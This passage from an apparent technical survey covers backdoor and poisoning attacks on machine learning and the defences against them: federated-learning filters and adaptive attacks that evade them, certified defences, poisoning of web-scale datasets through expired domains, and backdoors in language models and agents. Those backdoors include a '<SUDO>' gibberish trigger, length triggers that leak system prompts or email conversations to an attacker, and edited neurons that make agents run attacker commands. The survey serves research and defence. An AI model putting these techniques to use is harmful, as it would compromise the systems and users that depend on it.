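**FLTrust** (2020) requires the server to have a small clean dataset, called the root data. The server trains on it to get its own update Δ₀ and gives each client the trust score

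sᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, Δ₀)).

In FLTrust, the server computes its own update, Δ₀, from a small trusted dataset called the root data. It rescales every client's update to the length of Δ₀ and averages them, giving more weight to updates whose direction is closer to that of Δ₀. An update that points away from Δ₀ has no effect, however long it is. FLTrust can work even if most clients are malicious, but only if the root data resemble the clients' data.

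**FLAME** (2022) sorts updates into groups by the angles between them and keeps the largest group, on the assumption that most clients are honest. It then shortens long updates to the median length and adds noise to the result.

Lian and colleagues tested three of these filters on CIFAR-10 against four attackers using the whole trigger, which had an ASR of 87.0% with no filter:

| Filter | ASR | Clean accuracy | Malicious updates accepted |
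|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 84.5% | 5.2% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 81.5% | 21.8% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 86.5% | 63.5% |

FLTrust accepted most of the malicious updates but still greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR), probably because it gave them little weight. Splitting the trigger didn't help the attackers get past any of the filters. The ASR with a split trigger was between 3.0% and 8.8%.

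### When honest clients disagree

All four filters have trouble if the clients' data differ, as they usually do in practice. One hospital may see mostly children and another mostly old people. If Fₖ(w) is the average loss of the model w on client k's data, a short period of training gives the update

Δₖ ≈ −η · ∇Fₖ(w),

where η is the step size. At the best global model for equally weighted clients, the gradients ∇Fₖ(w) add up to zero. If the clients all have similar data, each gradient is also close to zero, and the honest updates nearly coincide. If the data differ, each client still pulls the model towards its own data, and the pulls merely cancel out. However long training continues, the honest updates stay far apart.

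When honest updates differ widely, a malicious update can differ from them too without being rejected. Suppose that a server uses Krum with 20 clients, eight of them malicious, and that any two honest updates are a squared distance of 10 apart. Krum scores each update by adding up its ten smallest squared distances to the others, then chooses the update with the lowest score. An honest update scores 10 × 10 = 100. The eight attackers all send the same update, at a squared distance d from every honest one. Seven of their ten smallest distances are zero, so they score 3d, and Krum chooses their update if d is below about 33. In ordinary distance, it can be 1.8 times as far from the honest updates as they are from each other. If the squared distance between honest updates were 1 instead of 10, d would have to be below about 3.3.

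The filters can also reject honest clients. In Lian and colleagues' experiments, Multi-Krum discarded two of the ten updates in every round, although attackers sent only 0.4 of the ten on average. It therefore discarded an average of at least 1.6 honest updates per round, and the clients with the most unusual data were the most likely to have theirs discarded. If only those clients have pictures of some class, the model may never learn it well. FoolsGold can penalize honest clients whose data are nearly identical, because it treats similar updates as a sign of collusion. FLTrust gives little weight to clients whose data are unlike the server's.

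An edge-case attack exploits the same difficulty. A client with unusual but correctly labelled photographs and a client with unusual, mislabelled ones can send the server similar updates.

### Hammer and Anvil

The attackers in Lian and colleagues' tests did not try to evade the filters. Fenaux and colleagues study an attacker who does, and they assume this attacker knows the filter, its settings and every honest update before sending a malicious one.

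Their theory rests on a single quantity, the expected distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

δ = ‖E[average honest update] − E[average malicious update]‖.

Filters and limits on length, which they call the anvil, work against attacks with a large δ because these stand out or run into the limit. Repairs such as fine-tuning on clean images, the hammer, work against attacks with a small δ, because weakly planted backdoors are easy to erase. Let δ₁ be the distance above which the filter stops every attack, and δ₂ the distance below which the repair erases every backdoor. An attack can then succeed only if

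δ₂ ≤ δ ≤ δ₁.

If a server uses only one kind of defence, the range is bounded at only one end. If it uses both kinds, the range may be narrow, and Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that for some pairs of defences it is empty because δ₂ ≥ δ₁.

Researchers designed attacks on 13 defences and ran seven of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. Against Krum, the attacker mixes the malicious update with the average honest one, keeping as much of the malicious update as possible while still passing Krum's selection. Against a limit on update length, the attacker sends an update of exactly the maximum length. Each of the seven defences failed against four attackers or fewer, and three of them, including fine-tuning alone, failed against one.

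Fenaux and colleagues then added fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images, fewer than an average client has. They count a defence as broken when the ASR reaches about 50%. The last two columns of the table show results for the smallest number of attackers that broke the combination, or for eight attackers if no number tested broke it. Median of means, in the last row, averages the updates within random groups and takes the median of those averages.

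| Filter | Attackers needed, filter alone | ASR | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | more than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | more than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | more than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Limit on length | 1 | 90.5% | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

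Fenaux and colleagues call the first three combinations undefeated. That is true by their threshold, but a backdoor that works on 35.5% of triggered images could still be useful to an attacker who can try several times. These combinations also lower clean accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points from the 84.6% that an undefended model reached with eight attackers.

The three combinations also limited ASRs to between 12.6% and 37.9% when the clients' data differed, but clean accuracy fell further, to between 70.1% and 74.3%. The differences in data had no consistent effect on the filters alone. Multi-Metrics failed against two attackers instead of four, while FLAME failed against four instead of two.

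Older attacks did badly against the combinations. DBA and Neurotoxin had attack success rates of at most 4.0% with eight attackers, and model replacement did better only against Krum with fine-tuning, where it reached 21.7%.

The theory's main weakness is that it describes an attack by a single distance, δ. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the filter is also the best attack on the filter and fine-tuning combined, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest δ that the filter will accept. But two updates with the same δ can point in different directions, and one may survive fine-tuning much better than the other. Neurotoxin relies on such a difference, although the version in these tests didn't adapt to the filters. An attacker who trained against both the filter and fine-tuning might still get past them.

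## Provable guarantees, and noise as a defence (2019 to 2026)

Some defences limit how much a small number of training records can change the model, whatever those records contain, rather than looking for poison. They may also come with a certificate, a proof that a particular prediction can't change as long as the attacker stays within a stated budget.

### Voting over disjoint data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into k parts and train a separate model on each. A fixed rule assigns every image to a part using only the image itself. In their experiments, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by k. Adding or removing an image therefore changes only one model, provided that training uses fixed random seeds and a fixed order of images. The k models vote on the class of each new image, and ties go to the lowest-numbered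 class.

Suppose class a wins with n_a votes and the runner-up, b, has n_b. At worst, one added or removed image makes one model switch its vote from a to b, which narrows the gap by two. After ρ changes, the gap is still at least n_a − n_b − 2ρ. The prediction is therefore safe for up to

ρ = ⌊(n_a − n_b − t) / 2⌋

changes, where t is 0 if a would win a tie with b and 1 if it would lose.

For example, 250 models might give 140 votes to "bird", 60 to "truck" and the remaining 50 to other classes. The gap is 80, so 40 changes could at worst produce a tie at 100 votes each. The certificate is 40 if "bird" wins ties and 39 if it doesn't. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may land in a different part. The certificate therefore covers 20 altered images if "bird" wins ties and 19 if it doesn't.

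Real votes are rarely this clear on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table gives the number of changes for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified:

| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
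| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The certificate can never exceed k/2, so a large certificate requires many models. But adding models leaves each one with fewer images to learn from, and the models disagree more. Digits are simple enough that a majority vote of 3,000 poor models still classifies them well. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 lowers both the accuracy and the certificate.

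Most of the attacks on CIFAR-10 make far more changes than these guarantees cover. Certifying a prediction against 150 added images would require the winning class to lead by at least 300 votes, which is impossible with 250 models. Eminence altered only five images, but each alteration counts as two changes, for a total of ten. The 50-model vote can certify half of the test images against at most nine.

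The certificate, however, is calculated for the worst case, in which one poisoned image gives the attacker complete control of a model's vote and all the poisoned images can be chosen to change the prediction on a single test image. A real backdoor has to work on many test images, and one poisoned image among 1,000 may not be enough to plant it. The vote may therefore resist many attacks that use more poisoned images than the certificate covers.

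Levine and Feizi get much larger certificates when the attacker can change labels but not images. All the models share features learned without labels from the whole training set, and only the labels are divided among them. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models reached 89.0% accuracy, and half of the test images were certified against up to 392 changed labels. This version can't certify anything against a trigger in the training images, because an altered image could affect the shared features and therefore every vote.

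*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates from the general method by reusing each sample in several models, following a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean samples to classify a test image correctly, a training set of N samples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If so, both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the learner that needs the least data. Large improvements would then have to come from models that learn from fewer images, rather than from better voting schemes.

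### What the vote guarantees for a triggered image

The certificate applies to any fixed test image, including one with a trigger. It doesn't depend on the trigger's size or shape, so it covers patches, warps and random noise. The guarantee holds whether the certificate is computed from the clean or the poisoned training set, so the defender doesn't need the clean one. If models trained on poisoned data classify a frog image with a trigger as "frog" with a certificate of 39, and the attacker made no more than 39 changes to the training set, models trained on the clean data would also classify it as "frog".

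But the certificate guarantees only that the two predictions match, and both could be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore states that the vote can be used against backdoors only if the trigger does not fool models trained without poisoned data. An arbitrary corner patch will usually meet this condition, but a pattern computed to resemble the target class, as in Narcissus, may not. Heavy grain could also mislead models each trained on only 200 photographs.

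### Noise in the training images

The guarantee in *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) requires a limit on the size of the trigger instead of the number of changes. It uses randomised smoothing, which replaces one prediction with a vote over many noisy copies of the data. The defender adds fresh Gaussian noise to every training image, trains a model, and repeats this up to 1,000 times. If the noise is much stronger than the trigger, the noisy training sets look almost the same with and without the trigger, so the vote shouldn't change much.

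Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, r the number of poisoned images, and δ the pattern added to each of them. Let p_A be a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's. The prediction is certified if

‖δ‖₂ < σ / (2√r) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The guarantee has a small chance of error, which Weber and colleagues set at 0.1%, because the defender estimates the vote from a limited number of models.

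The √r makes this limit very strict. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, σ was 0.2. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 × 2.56 = 0.256 for one poisoned image and 0.021 for 150. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such experiments, 0.021 is equivalent to 5.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. A trigger could then change at most 28 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by one step each.

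Weber and colleagues tested triggers with an L2 norm of 0.1, or about 25 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, such a trigger changes each value by less than half a step, giving a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 55 dB. The weaker of NoiseAttack's two levels of white noise, with a standard deviation of 5, has an L2 norm of about 277, which is far outside RAB's certificate. There is still reason to expect some protection, because RAB adds noise with a standard deviation of 51, which should make NoiseAttack's two levels harder to tell apart. With RAB's noise added, their standard deviations of 5 and 10 become 51.2 and 52.0.

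The main test used triggered images that had fooled an ordinary model. RAB classified about 24% of them correctly with a certificate on digits and CIFAR-10, and 9% to 16% on ImageNette. Including correct predictions without a certificate, its accuracy was about 43% on CIFAR-10 and 30% to 39% on ImageNette. Spectral signatures, which offer no guarantee, did better on ImageNette against a four-pixel trigger (52.8%, compared with RAB's 38.4%) but worse against a faint fixed noise pattern (18.4%, compared with RAB's 29.9%).

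Clean accuracy fell by only about three points, but the CIFAR-10 models were weak to begin with, at about 60%. Weber and colleagues had fine-tuned them on 0.1% of the training data, or 50 images.

The guarantee also doesn't cover changes to the labels. It compares the model with one trained on the same images without the trigger, but with the attacker's labels. If the attacker labelled 50 frogs "truck", both models are trained on those 50 wrong labels. Levine and Feizi therefore say the certificate covers only clean-label attacks. They also point out that the limit applies to the total change over the whole training set, which is why it is so small.

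### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy (DP) to stop a published result from revealing much about any one person's data. It limits the influence of each record, so it also limits what a poisoned record can do. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set A of possible models,

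P[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ.

Here δ is a small probability, not a trigger. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. To apply the definition to a backdoor, let A be the set of all models that classify a certain frog image containing the trigger as "truck". One poisoned record can then raise the probability of getting such a model to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ.

The protection weakens quickly with more records. Suppose δ is zero and the attacker changes k records. Changing them one at a time produces a chain of datasets, each differing from the last in one record. Every step can multiply the probability by e^ε, so the whole chain can multiply it by

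e^ε · e^ε · … · e^ε = e^(kε).

For ε = 1 and three records, this factor is e³ ≈ 20, so an outcome with a 1% chance after clean training could have a chance of up to about 20% after poisoning. With five records the factor is 148, which puts the bound for that outcome above 100%, so it rules out nothing. Keeping the factor at e (about 2.7) for 150 poisoned records requires an ε of 1/150, or about 0.007. A nonzero δ also grows, by a factor of about 11 for three records at ε = 1.

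The standard way to train a network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the trainer takes a batch of b examples and does the following:

1. Compute the gradient g(x) for each example separately.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a bound C, using ḡ(x) = g(x) / max(1, ‖g(x)‖₂ / C).
3. Add up the shortened gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_m · C to every coordinate, and divide by b.

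With a clipping threshold of C = 10, a gradient of length 40 shrinks to length 10, and one of length 6 stays the same. A mislabelled image often has a large gradient, so clipping tends to reduce it more than the gradient of an image the model already classifies well. Adding or removing one example can change the sum of the clipped gradients by at most C, so the noise is proportional to C.

The multiplier σ_m depends on ε, δ and the number of steps, because every step uses up some of the privacy budget. For 125 steps, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, used a multiplier of 10.7 for ε = 5 and 45.2 for ε = 1. (They are a different team from the researchers behind ISSBA and those behind ABL.)

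Weber and colleagues found that combining this kind of training with RAB did not significantly improve certified accuracy, although both limit the effect of small changes in the data.

### Clipping and weak noise in federated learning

A federated server can clip whole client updates in the same way. If n clients have equal weight and no update can be longer than M, then m malicious clients can move the global model by at most mM/n in a round.

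In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, each with about 100 images. The server picked 30 clients per round, one of them malicious. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled versions of those digits. The attacker also knew the clipping bound and trained to stay within it.

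In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 let the attacker move the model by at most 0.1 per round, which stopped the attack with almost no effect on accuracy. A bound of 5 didn't stop it, but combining that bound with a little Gaussian noise weakened the backdoor without much loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues call this "weak" differential privacy because the noise, which they chose to disrupt the attack, was too small to provide reasonable privacy. They don't give a rule for choosing the bound or the noise.

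Their result may not carry over to other attacks, because the backdoor they tested had no added trigger and the honest clients' correct labels worked against it. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Fenaux and colleagues, limiting the length of updates did not stop one attacker among 20 clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tested clipping and noise on a word-prediction model in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. The backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round, and the settings that stopped it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

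Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro tested more datasets in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020). On CIFAR-10, clipping alone lowered the backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26% without affecting accuracy on the main task. It was less effective on text, leaving success rates of about 62%, 60% and 70% for three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments. Local DP, in which each client adds noise before sending anything, lowered these to 45%, 43% and 55% at ε = 1.7. In another of their experiments, however, local DP with ε = 3 reduced accuracy on the main task to 62%, significantly worse than with clipping or weak noise.

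Under secure aggregation, the server can't measure the length of each update. Sun and colleagues suggest that clients could prove cryptographically that their updates are within the bound, but in 2019 doing this efficiently was still an open problem.

### Certificates for federated models

Differential privacy can also give a certificate for a prediction. Let p_a be the probability, over the randomness of training, that a model trained on clean data assigns an image to class a, and let p_b be the probability for the next most likely class. If δ is zero, k poisoned records can lower the first to no less than e^(−kε) · p_a and raise the second to no more than e^(kε) · p_b. Class a therefore remains the most likely as long as

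k < ln(p_a / p_b) / (2ε).

With p_a = 0.9 and p_b = 0.05, the right-hand side is 1.4 for ε = 1, so the prediction is safe against one poisoned record. For ε = 0.1, it is safe against 14. The certificate applies to the most likely prediction over many training runs, so a defender can't get it directly from a single trained model.

Xie, Long and colleagues derived guarantees of this kind for federated learning in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks* (2023). If the privacy guarantee covers whole clients, k is the number of malicious clients, each of which can change all of its data. If it covers individual records, k is the number of poisoned records, so a client with 250 poisoned images adds 250 to k.

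CRFL (2021) is closer to RAB but adds noise to the model instead of the images. In each round, the server clips the global model's weights and adds Gaussian noise to them. At test time, the prediction is the majority vote over many noisy copies of the final model. The certificate covers backdoors of limited size and depends on the number of attackers, the amount of data they poison and the length of training.

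### When privacy noise hides the attacker

These guarantees hold only if the noise is actually added. In some federated systems, clients don't trust the server with their exact updates, so each one runs DP-SGD on its own data. A malicious client can skip the noise. Li and colleagues studied servers that rely on this kind of privacy together with filters such as Multi-Krum and FLAME.

Noise makes updates harder to compare. Suppose two attackers send identical updates of length 10 to a model with a million weights, and each adds its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per weight. The noise in each update has a length of about 0.5 × √1,000,000 = 500. It lowers the cosine between the two updates from 1 to an average of 100 / (100 + 250,000) ≈ 0.0004. The cosine between two unrelated updates randomly varies by about 0.001 either side of zero, so a filter that looks for updates pointing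 in the same direction can't distinguish the attackers from anyone else.

Adding the noise therefore helps an attacker hide among honest clients, whose updates are also noisy, but it weakens the backdoor. Li and colleagues designed RING, an attack in which malicious clients coordinate their noise so that each update looks like a private one, but the noise cancels when the server adds the updates together.

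In the main experiments, 30 of 120 clients took part in each round, and six of the 30 were malicious. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs) on MNIST with ε = 5 when the clients had different mixes of digits:

| Filter | Attackers apply the noise | Attackers skip the noise | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 99.95% | 99.98% |
| DeepSight | 95.6% | 10.7% | 99.99% |
| Multi-Krum | 77.5% | 99.99% | 100% |
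| FLAME | 69.3% | 11.4% | 99.99% |
| MESAS | 79.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| FreqFed | 12.1% | 100% | 100% |
| FLShield | 82.2% | 91.9% | 99.96% |

DeepSight and FLAME accepted only 4% and 2% of the updates from attackers who skipped the noise. Multi-Krum accepted 98% of them but only 42% of the honest updates. This fits the way Multi-Krum works, since it selects updates that are close to each other, and privacy noise spreads out the honest updates but not the attackers'.

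The noise alone did little to stop the backdoor at ε = 5. At ε = 1 it lowered the ASR to 77.3% with no filter, but RING still reached at least 98.9% with or without a filter. Over four datasets and the six filters, the average ASR was 90.3% for RING, 57.5% for attackers who applied the noise and 51.9% for those who skipped it. Results for the two simpler attacks varied widely, with standard deviations of 39 and 47 points.

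RING's results are consistent with the privacy theorems. The guarantee in these experiments protects individual records held by clients who follow the procedure, and the attackers don't follow it. Even if they did, a client with 500 digits, half of them poisoned, would have changed k = 250 records. At ε = 5, the factor e^(kε) is then e^1250, so the theorems offer no protection against this attack.

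RING also has weaknesses. It needs at least two malicious clients in the same round, and with exactly two, MESAS reduced its ASR on MNIST to 3.9%. When the server picked clients at random and 5% of all clients were malicious, the ASR on MNIST was between 21% and 72%, depending on the filter. Malicious updates are also harder to hide when privacy is weaker. At ε = 10, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed each reduced the ASR on MNIST to below 15%.

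The models were often poor. Accuracy on MNIST was about 90%, but in one set of CIFAR-10 runs with RING and no filter, it was about 27%, even with the weak privacy setting of ε = 20. The text model scored 53% to 67% on a two-class task. At ε = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained without any attack reached 12%, close to guessing. The MNIST results are therefore the best evidence that RING threatens a model someone might use. None of the tests included repairs after training, such as the fine-tuning on clean images that Fenaux and colleagues combined with filters.

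### The cost of countermeasures

Li and colleagues considered several defences against RING. In one, the server discards updates at random to stop the attackers' noise from cancelling out. On MNIST, this lowered the ASR only slightly, in part because the noise still partly cancels among the remaining updates, and it reduced accuracy more noticeably.

The server could also set a deadline for each round, since the attackers need time to coordinate. Li and colleagues estimate that an honest client would need about 5.9 seconds for a round of CIFAR-10 training and communication, and a malicious one about 6.7. A limit of around 6 seconds would separate them if every client had the same hardware and connection. In practice it would also exclude honest clients with slow devices, so the model would learn mostly from clients with fast devices.

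Adding strong noise at the server, after combining the updates, had the largest effect. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on MNIST from 99.9% to 42.5%, but accuracy fell from 88.2% to 11.2%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The noise degraded the honest clients' contributions more because those clients had already added their own.

If clients trust the server, it could clip their updates and add noise once to the sum, instead of having each client add its own. Attackers would then have no client noise to imitate. But clients would have to either reveal their exact updates to the server or use secure aggregation, which would prevent the server from filtering them.

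## Backdoors in pre-trained and language models (2021 to 2026)

Most of the attacks described so far target a classifier that one team trains on labelled images for a single task. Developers now often start from a large model that someone else trained on images and text from the web. An attacker can poison the web pages or tamper with the model before others download it, and the backdoor may then reach every system built on that model. BadNets showed in 2017 that a backdoor can partly survive when the victim retrains a downloaded network.

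### Pictures and captions from the web

OpenAI's CLIP learns from images and their captions instead of class labels. One network turns an image a into a vector f(a), and another turns a caption b into a vector g(b). Training makes the inner product f(a) · g(b) large for matching pairs and small for mismatched ones. To classify an image, the user compares its vector with those of sentences such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

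Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, pasted a small checkerboard patch onto various images and paired them with captions about the target class. The model can fit each pair by moving either the caption's vector or the image's, and the attacker needs it to move the image's. They therefore used many different captions, since moving the vectors of the patched images is easier than moving the vector of every caption.

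Poisoning 300 of 3 million pairs (0.01%) gave the backdoor an attack success rate (ASR) of about 50%. Targeted poisoning, which has no trigger, needed only three pairs to make the model misclassify one chosen image in 40% of trials. As with labelled data, poisoned examples make up a larger share of the examples about the target class than of the whole dataset.

Two years later, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could get poison into such a dataset. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains. Anyone who buys one can replace its images, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the replacements.

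An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 70,000 images) for $60. Carlini and Terzis had poisoned the same share, but this attacker can't change the captions, so they have to find images whose captions already suit the attack. An attacker with $1,000 could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets.

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the site saves articles to its official copies in a predictable order. An attacker can change an article just before it is saved, and the change stays in the copy even after an editor removes it from the live page.

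Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of every image so that users can reject any that have changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. The check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing, and it misses images that were already poisoned when the maintainer first listed them. For Wikipedia, they suggested saving articles in random order or waiting for moderators to correct them before saving.

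### 250 documents

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Larger models usually train on more text, so an attacker who needed to poison a fixed percentage of it would have to write more documents for each new generation of models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed percentage. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

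The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text and repeated each set-up three times, training 72 models in total. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger "<SUDO>", then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. This output is harmless, and researchers can measure it without first training the model to act as an assistant.

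They measured gibberish by its perplexity. For a text of n tokens this is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after the ones before it. A model that chooses evenly among 50 tokens has a perplexity of 50. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

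The mixture model of Wang and colleagues offers one explanation, since adding clean text without the trigger doesn't contradict the planted rule. It doesn't explain why 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. Attacks needed more poisoned samples in total when each training step contained many of them, so Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data.

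They found the same pattern in two other experiments. In one, they continued training a public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned samples the attack needed.

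Souly and colleagues report that their pre-training backdoors did not survive the later training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents can compromise a finished assistant. Continued training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They didn't test models above 13 billion parameters, defences, or complicated behaviour such as an agent taking harmful actions in particular situations. They cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived safety training, especially in larger models.

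### Length as the trigger

A model can easily learn a rare string as a trigger, but a defender can also search for that string. The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) needs no particular words and activates when the input reaches a certain length. Like the noise level in NoiseAttack, input length is a quantity rather than a pattern.

A language model can detect length because it receives information about each token's position. Wen and colleagues tested a model whose backdoor responded to texts of 90 tokens or more by giving it texts of 30 to 60 tokens with altered position numbers. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect, and the model chose the target class for 24.2% of the texts, about the share that belongs there anyway. Doubling the spacing between positions raised this to 81.7%, and tripling it to 100%. The model had therefore learned to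 respond to the distances between tokens rather than the number of tokens.

With 90 poisoned samples, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 91.4% on a task that sorts news into four topics. The ASR counts texts that already belong to the target class, so even a clean model scores 25%. Ordinary training data contain long texts with correct labels, which weaken the attack. Adding 100 of these texts reduced the ASR to 94.9% for a trigger that covers every length above a threshold, and to 78.1% for a trigger of one exact length.

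In another experiment, the backdoored model output its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the company that deploys it, even for prompts that were not in its training data. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the unrelated news task, and the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor.

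A user could also set off the backdoor unknowingly, because conversations get longer in normal use. Wen and colleagues trained a model to email a conversation to an attacker once the conversation was long enough. The model wrote the correct email command in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of those with at least 700. Only 32 conversations were in the longer group, and a real leak would also require software that carries out the command.

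### A backdoor that waits for adaptation

An attacker who supplies a trained model can plan for how users will adapt it. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) targets visual prompt learning, a way to adapt an image classifier with few resources. The user leaves the downloaded model unchanged and learns a border of pixels to put around every image, so that ten of the model's original outputs can stand for the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

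The attacker alternates between learning such a border, as the customer would, and training the model. The training loss has three parts. One trains the model to assign images with both the border and the trigger to the target class, and the other two preserve its accuracy on the new task and on its original one. A small white square had an ASR of 98.7% on a backdoored ResNet50 adapted to CIFAR-10, compared with 12.4% on a clean model adapted in the same way.

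The trigger is supposed to do nothing until the customer adds a border. Yang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, the original task, and found that the target class received 0.10% of triggered images, which is what one class in 1,000 would get anyway. But other numbers from this test look wrong. The backdoored ResNet50 misclassified 24.16% of triggered images, exactly the same as the clean network, but about 28% of ordinary images, and adding a white square is unlikely to have made it more accurate.

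Yang and colleagues tried six defences. Neural Cleanse and another detector, ABS, classified all six backdoored models as clean. MNTD, a classifier trained on examples of clean and backdoored models, caught both versions of one network but missed most of the others. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the backdoor's dormancy. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* gives the same explanation, that models are scanned only before the backdoor activates. However, Yang and colleagues ran these three detectors on models that already had a border, so dormancy can't fully explain the failures.

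The other three defences try to remove the backdoor. Neural Attention Distillation left the ResNet50's ASR at 99.1%, and D-BR also failed. The pruning method CLP removed the backdoor, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.5% to 52.1%. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure because the model is no longer useful. But a clean ResNet18 adapted in the same way reaches only 54.1%, so most of the accuracy lost to pruning had been gained from the attacker's own training on CIFAR-10 images.

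The attacker also has to know roughly what the customer will use the model for, and the customer has to match old and new classes as the supplier recommends. When Yang and colleagues prepared the attack with face photographs and then adapted the model to CIFAR-10, the ASR was 79.3% but accuracy was only 11.5%, so a customer would have rejected the model.

### A few edited neurons

Microsoft's Lazarus attack needs no poisoned data, only the ability to change a finished model's weights. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, aimed it at agents, language models that can run commands on a computer. (They are a different team from the researchers behind Narcissus and I-BAU.) The last block of such a model contains thousands of neurons. Each responds to the text so far with some strength aₙ and pushes the model towards certain next tokens, in a direction wₙ, so the block's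 output is

Σₙ aₙ · wₙ.

Some neurons have almost no effect on the model's output for ordinary text. The attacker edits a few of them to respond to the trigger, and each then pushes the model towards one token of a command. The command can be short because it can download and run a longer program.

On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, editing seven neurons using 23 examples gave an attack success rate of 98.8%. On Qwen3.6-27B, editing six neurons gave 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. The command never appeared in the test texts without the trigger. Edited versions of Qwen3.6-27B completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

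The researchers measured these success rates on recorded agent sessions, checking whether the model predicted each token of the command when given the correct earlier tokens. The rates don't show how often an agent working freely would complete the attack.

### Which image defences carry over

Language models have versions of most image defences, but text makes several of them harder to use:

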